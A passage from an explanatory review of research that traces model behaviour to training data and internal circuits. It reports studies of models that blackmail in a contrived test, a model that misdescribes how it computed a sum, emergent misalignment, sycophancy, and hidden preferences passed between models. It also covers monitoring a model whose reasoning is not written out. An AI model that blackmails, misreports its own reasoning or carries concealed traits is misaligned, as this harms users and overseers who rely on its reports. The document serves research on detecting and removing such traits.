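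Dai argued that if removing each piece of data in turn leaves the output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one piece. This is reasonable as a claim about individual images, but images can also matter as a group. If either of two near-identical photographs is enough to produce an effect, removing only one wouldn't change the output, but removing both would. Similarly, an output can depend on what thousands of examples have in common without depending on any one of them. Language models may also behave differently from image models, particularly for facts that only a few documents state.

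We still need to explain which shared properties of the data matter, and single documents may be the wrong unit for finding them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a small language model. Removing the most influential 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues separated these and suppressed only the relevant 2 percent of tokens during pretraining, toxicity in models of up to a billion parameters fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

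Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, instead grouped documents into larger units, because they found document-level scores too noisy to show which parts of a corpus supported which abilities. They sorted the training corpus of OLMo3-7B, a fully open language model, into 576 regions, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and averaged TrackStar scores within each region. The regions that supported SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, were unlike those that supported two science tests and a test of social science knowledge. SocialIQA's strongest region, text about literature in the format of customer support, scored negatively for the other three tests.

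Matlin and colleagues checked the map by training the model to forget highly ranked documents and comparing the damage with that from forgetting random documents on the same topic. Forgetting the highly ranked documents lowered the model's SocialIQA score by a median of 1.6 percentage points more. The extra damage was 0.2 points on each of two other tests, too small to distinguish reliably from zero, and on the fourth test forgetting the random documents did slightly more harm. The evidence supports the map for one ability out of four. The project took about 37,000 hours on high-end graphics processors and covered less than 0.5% of the documents in the corpus.

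The odd pairing of literature and customer support may also partly reflect the form of the answers. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared gradients for seven answer formats across eight models. Answers with the same structure had similar gradients even when the tasks differed, while answers to the same task had almost unrelated gradients when their structures differed. The answers in the OLMo3 study came from a version of the model tuned to follow instructions, and helpful, conversational answers look a lot like customer support.

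### Tracing a circuit in a production model

In March 2025, two Anthropic papers applied circuit analysis to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was publicly available at the time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used it to study a range of behaviors in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The first step is to build a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the output of the MLP blocks from a dictionary of features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the layers after it. For Haiku, the dictionary had 30 million features. The reproduction is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms equal to the difference. They also fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed for that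 prompt.

The second step is to draw an attribution graph of the features that were active on that prompt. With attention fixed, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

effect of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is how active the source feature was, and wₛₜ is the total strength of the direct connections from s to t. The effects from all sources, including the error terms, add up to the target's input, apart from a constant. Software removes the parts of the graph that contribute little. Researchers then examine the remaining features, decide what each one stands for, and group similar ones by hand.

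The graph comes from a copy of the model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. The third step tests it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

One example was the sum 36 + 59, for which the graph had two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, while the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. That explanation was wrong, and a list of arithmetic texts from the model's training data would probably have suggested the same one, since many of them teach the school method.

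Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that each prompt took a few hours of labor, even when it was only tens of words long, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. The graphs hold attention fixed, so they cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

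Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reported a preliminary study of Haiku on 129 two-choice questions. Haiku answered them all correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48 percent when the user stated a harmful purpose. The researchers found that features for harm and refusal interacted to turn attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

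A graph also explains only one prompt. Reading a model's circuits directly from its weights would explain the model more generally, but *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this is difficult. Models pack many features into a limited space, which can create strong connections between features that never act together. Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a one-layer transformer.

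### Two explanations of answering across languages

Both approaches have been used to study how a model applies what it learned in one language to another. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages and led to shared features for largeness. Other features tracked the prompt's language and selected the right word. The researchers could replace the request for an opposite with a request for a synonym, swap "small" for "hot", or change the output language, and the answer changed to match.

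Grosse and colleagues' result with Korean and Turkish is consistent with this. Both studies also found more sharing across languages in larger models. In Anthropic's comparison, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. But the two studies used different models and prompts, so neither directly confirms the other.

The two explanations also leave different things unexplained. The influence scores suggest that English stories about survival made a Korean answer more likely. They don't show whether Korean text mattered more, because the experiment started from the top English sequences. They also don't show how the model connected the two languages, although shared features are an obvious candidate. The circuit shows the connection and lets researchers manipulate it, but it doesn't show whether the shared features came from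 translations, bilingual web pages or separate texts on similar subjects. The circuit explanation has better experimental support, because researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the output change. Nobody ran the equivalent test for the influence scores, which would be to retrain the model without the English stories.

### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the whole mechanistic program is a mistake. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. They say that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of a model that takes up terabytes, including the unusual cases where safety problems tend to arise.

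Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the record of mechanistic interpretability, calling the returns on a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". They point out that in 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

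The argument about size is weaker against explanations of single outputs. The graph for 36 + 59 is short because most of the model has little to do with that sum. But the point about unusual cases still applies, since a graph for one prompt is little help in predicting how the model will behave on the next. Both criticisms also apply to data attribution, which spreads influence over a huge number of documents and can also be sensitive to format. As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott favor representation engineering, not data attribution. Representation engineering also looks inside the model, finding and adjusting patterns of activity across many neurons.

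One practitioner commented on the essay with results from a small fine-tuned Llama model. Removing individual features barely changed the model's predictions in 13 of 15 cases, which is consistent with the essay's argument. But some groups of features that were active together had effects two to seven times as large as that of the best single feature. This is slight evidence that the line between studying components and studying larger patterns is less sharp than the essay implies.

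The leading research teams have since moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with measurable results. A year later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-standing aim of fully decomposing models. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

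Neither team concluded that looking inside models is useless. One of Lindsey's reasons for the shift is a growing need to do so. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more. Investigators of recent misconduct by AI systems have also needed to know what a model was representing when it acted. Some of the newer tools are much simpler than circuit tracing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced the J++ lens, which uses a single linear map to read out the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. It does not trace how the model computed them.

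Data attribution can still be run on far more outputs than circuit tracing can explain, but that comparison overstates its advantage. Influence functions rank training documents for every query, whether or not the top documents influenced the output, while a failed attribution graph is often visibly incomplete. Circuit researchers counted their failures and found a success rate of about a quarter. No comparable figure exists for influence functions on the shutdown query and others like it, because checking the rankings would require pretraining a large model again.

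## What each approach adds to the other

Knowing which training examples produced a behavior is not always enough to understand it, because some examples have a large, measurable effect that nothing in their content explains.

### Random numbers and a favorite animal

Anthropic described an early case, called subliminal learning. A teacher model told to love owls generated lists of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those lists showed an increased preference for owls. The effect also appeared with other animals, trees and misaligned behavior, and when the teacher wrote code or chains of reasoning instead of numbers.

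Since a teacher produced those numbers, they could have contained some hidden trace of its preference. Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They took about 20,000 prompts asking a model to continue a list of numbers and used a program to fill in each reply with random numbers from 0 to 999. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on all of these examples. They used gradients from that copy to estimate how much training on each number would push the model toward naming a chosen animal as its favorite instead of one of 16 others. Then they fine-tuned the original model on the same examples but left some numbers out of the loss, so the model still saw them but was not trained to predict them.

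Before fine-tuning, the model named the elephant 17 percent of the time. Leaving out the 27 percent of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants raised this to 80 percent, while leaving out the 27 percent that pushed hardest toward elephants cut it to almost zero. Leaving out random numbers changed very little. The rate for cats rose from 2 to 54 percent, but animals the model rarely named, such as snakes, reached only 6 to 8 percent. The effect was spread across many numbers rather than concentrated in a small set. When Long and Paulo left out one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from one tenth to the next, from 1 to 50 percent.

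Retraining confirmed that the scores were accurate here, at least for large groups of numbers. But a complete list of the influential numbers wouldn't explain why the model likes elephants. The most effective numbers also differed between models, and even between training runs that used the same recipe with different seeds and data orders. A number's effect must therefore depend on the parameters of the model that learns from it, so the numbers alone can't explain the preference. Long and Paulo call their results preliminary and are unsure why the method works.

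*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) partly explains the version with a teacher by looking inside two open models. The instruction to love owls affects the teacher much as a steering vector would (a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations). During fine-tuning, the student learns a vector that points in a similar direction, and this vector drives its new preference. That explains what the student picked up from the teacher's lists, which nobody could have learned by reading them. It doesn't fully explain Long and Paulo's result, because their random numbers came from no teacher, so the student had no vector to copy.

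### Traits that filtering does not remove

Random numbers are an artificial case, but a related problem occurs with ordinary text. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by another model, and the fine-tuned model can pick up an unwanted trait. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that deleting the answers that show the trait and training again often works surprisingly poorly.

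One study examined three traits in a version of Google's Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Date confusion and blackmail came largely from the model that had written the training answers. Having a different model write the answers to some small sets of prompts removed these two traits, but deleting those prompts did not. Changing which model wrote the answers had less effect on negative emotion.

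Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, reproduced much of this with open models. In one experiment, Conmy fine-tuned a Nemotron model on answers to 20,000 general prompts from a Gemma model that blackmails in nearly every run of the test scenario. The Nemotron model's blackmail rate rose from about 5 percent to 26 percent. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26 percent, but replacing the answers to those prompts with ones from a model that seldom blackmails lowered it to 9 percent.

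A second experiment used a Qwen teacher that often repeats Chinese government positions. A classifier flagged only 4 of its 20,000 answers as touching on politically sensitive topics in China. After fine-tuning on the remaining answers, the student still denied about 35 percent of documented facts on such topics, up from about 1 percent before. Subliminal learning is an unlikely cause, since it rarely occurs between models with different starting points, and the teacher and student came from different families. But behavior did not always transfer between models. A smaller Qwen student trained on the Gemma answers almost never blackmailed.

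Influence scores usually estimate the effect of deleting an answer, which is a different counterfactual from replacing it. By that standard, the role-play answers had no influence on blackmail, even though replacing them cut the rate by two thirds. The replacements probably taught the student something new about how to act in such scenes. If so, the drop doesn't show that the original answers were the source of the trait. Conmy's other results fit this reading, since adding 660 honest answers about China to the censorship data brought the denial rate down to about 5 percent without removing anything.

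Using attribution methods to choose which training examples to delete doesn't reliably remove a behavior. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried many standard methods on OLMo's fine-tuning data. For most behaviors, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users "your feelings are valid", targeted filtering had little effect. The cause might be spread across so many examples that removing a small set makes little difference, as with Dai and Gifford's images. Or the behavior might already exist after pretraining and fine-tuning merely brings it out, in which case searching the fine-tuning data would not find its origin.

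Attribution does better in some controlled settings. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) uses datasets from earlier work on "phantom transfer", in which a student model acquires a teacher model's hidden preference even after filters remove explicit references to it. Each dataset has a clean counterpart. One of the paper's methods, GradDiff, can identify the preference without being told what to look for.

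Figures for removing the preference appear in Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, so they deserve some caution. The preferences concerned Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom, and the same 12-billion-parameter Gemma model served as teacher and student. Before any removal, the student mentioned the favored subject 63 percent of the time. The researchers then replaced 1 percent of the tainted answers with clean ones:

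| How the researchers chose the answers | Mention rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 61% |
| A language model judged the text | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic, their new method | 31% |

Judging the answers by their text found some of the responsible ones, but MAGIC, which differentiates through the training run, found a more effective set. However, Barlark reports that the methods were expensive and that the researchers themselves considered the Gemma task unrealistically favorable. The data may also be easier to explain than it seems, since Conmy mentions signs that the original filters missed indirect hints, such as rain or fish and chips for the United Kingdom.

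### The training data behind a circuit

Circuit analysis can show how an induction head continues a repeated pattern, but not why training produced one. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan addressed this by replacing the query loss in the influence function with a measure of how well one attention head performs its task, such as how reliably an induction head finds the earlier occurrence of a token. They also restricted the gradients and the Hessian to that head's parameters and used EK-FAC to approximate the inverse Hessian. The resulting influence scores rank training examples by their estimated effect on the head.

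The researchers tested the rankings by retraining four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open models with a public training recipe, so they could repeat the original runs with the same seeds and data order. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scored every example in the part of training when the heads form. Blocking the gradients of at most 10 percent of these examples, chosen by score, delayed or suppressed the heads. Training on high-scoring examples an extra time made the heads form sooner. The same changes to randomly chosen examples had little effect.

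The top-ranked examples were easy to interpret, unlike Long and Paulo's numbers. Many were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML, database records and nonsense strings such as "Aczg" repeated many times. Text like this repeatedly trains a model to continue a pattern. Examples that scored highly for one induction head also tended to help the others.

Yet the heads eventually formed and reached similar strength whether the researchers removed the top examples or repeated them. In another test, the heads still strengthened noticeably when the researchers blocked the gradients of a random 95 percent of examples. The particular examples affected when the heads formed, but they don't explain why the model has induction heads at all. A better explanation is that repetition occurs throughout ordinary text, so a head that exploits it lowers the loss almost everywhere. A ranked list of examples can't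 show this because it is a property of the whole corpus.

A small part of the data would have seemed responsible from the scores alone, since the top 10 percent of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Grosse and colleagues found a similar concentration, which could mislead in the same way, because their models might have developed the same behaviors without the highest-scoring documents.

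Chen and colleagues also found that when their changes to the data improved or worsened induction heads, in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions, changed in the same direction. The researchers call this direct causal evidence that the heads support the ability, but the evidence is weaker than that because repetitive text could improve both independently. Disabling the heads in a trained model would better test whether the ability depends on them.

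For larger models, the evidence is only qualitative. The researchers ranked examples for OLMo-2 models with one billion and seven billion parameters and inspected the results, but they did not retrain the models because that would have taken too much compute.

### Tracing data to a concept inside the model

An influence function normally starts from a particular piece of text, so its top results may share that text's wording and not the behavior the researcher cares about. A sycophantic answer, for instance, can take countless forms. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a direction in the model's activations that represents the behavior. If v is that direction and a(x) is the list of activations on a prompt x, the measured quantity becomes

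f(θ) = v · a(x)

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. A high score now means that a training example strengthened the model's internal representation of a concept such as evil.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. Their four datasets contained misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or faulty mathematics, each mixed equally with harmless examples. They fine-tuned Qwen (seven billion parameters) and Llama (eight billion), ranked the data, removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. A language model then rated how evil the retrained models were, from 0 to 100. Concept Influence performed best on all four datasets for Qwen, and the findings were largely consistent for Llama and for sycophancy.

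It takes about as long as an ordinary influence function, but simplifying the formula makes it much faster. Kowal and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats the curvature as equal in every direction. They also dropped the terms that describe how the parameters link one input's activations to another's. Finally, they used the difference between two sets of activations as a stand-in for the remaining gradient. This gives a method that other researchers had already proposed, called projection difference:

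score = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

The score is high when the training answer expresses the concept more strongly than the model's own answer does. An even simpler method, the vector filter, saves time by leaving out the model's own answer, which then doesn't have to be generated. But it can give a high score to a training answer from which the model has little left to learn.

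For 1,000 training examples, an influence function took 1,161 seconds, projection difference took 142 and the vector filter took 57. In many of the tests, the faster methods filtered data about as well as influence functions did. Kowal and colleagues also report competitive results when filtering real post-training data for safety. But all of these methods need a direction for the concept in advance, so someone has to suspect the behavior before tracing it.

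The same kind of measurement inside a model can forecast the effect of data before training. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied the stage at which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They took the difference in activations between the two answers in each pair and compared it with directions that represent various values. Without training anything, they could predict how the model's values would change, with a Spearman correlation of 0.74.

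Investigators who have no access to the training data can also learn about it from changes inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can recover the subject from this bias. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. The test models included some that had acquired behaviors through subliminal learning. Neither method identifies particular training examples, but when the examples are lists of numbers, as they can be in subliminal learning, knowing what changed inside the model may be more useful than knowing which examples changed it.

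### Influence measured across nearby models

Timaeus, an AI safety research organization, uses singular learning theory to study both training data and model components. This branch of statistics deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings fit the data equally well.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They start from the trained parameters and take many small, partly random steps, which yields a sample of nearby settings that mostly have low loss. They then measure how the loss on a training example z varies with the quantity of interest f across the sample:

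influence of z on f = −Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

If settings that do better on z tend to have a higher f, the covariance is negative, and the minus sign makes the influence positive.

In the earlier example of fitting one parameter to 1, 2 and 6, suppose the sampler visits each value of θ with a probability proportional to e raised to minus the total loss. The values then spread around 3 with a variance of 1/6. The covariance between θ and the loss on the 6 is −1, so the influence is 1. Removing the 6 should therefore lower the answer by 1, as the influence function also predicted. The two methods can differ in a neural network, where the sample reflects the shape of the loss over a neighborhood and not just the curvature at one point.

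Kreer and colleagues applied the method to models with billions of parameters and reported state-of-the-art accuracy at predicting the results of retraining. They did not pretrain a model of that size again to check the method's scores.

The same calculation works at any point in training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the influence of one example on another can peak sharply or even change sign as a model moves from one stage of learning to the next. An example about robins might improve a model's predictions about sparrows while it is learning what birds have in common, then worsen them once it is learning to tell species apart. They showed such changes in a toy model that learns a hierarchy of categories, and found that shifts in influence between tokens matched known stages of learning in language models. Long and Paulo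 saw a related effect with their random numbers. When they left out the same shares of numbers, using scores from the original model raised the elephant rate to only 25 to 28 percent, while using scores from the fine-tuned copy raised it to as much as 83 percent.

*Studying Small Language Models with Susceptibilities* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a quantity called a susceptibility, which connects training data with model components. A susceptibility is an estimate of how a measurement tied to one component would respond if the training data shifted slightly, for instance toward computer code or legal text. It is computed from sampled parameter settings, without retraining, and can be split into contributions from individual tokens.

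Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for many components and types of data in a transformer with three million parameters. Patterns in these values separated the induction heads from heads that handle common short token sequences. Susceptibilities can therefore suggest which heads belong together without the known starting head that mechanistic data attribution needs. But Chen and colleagues describe earlier work linking data patterns to induction heads as mainly observational, and a susceptibility only predicts what different data would do. Testing that prediction would require changing the data and retraining the model, as Chen and colleagues did with Pythia.
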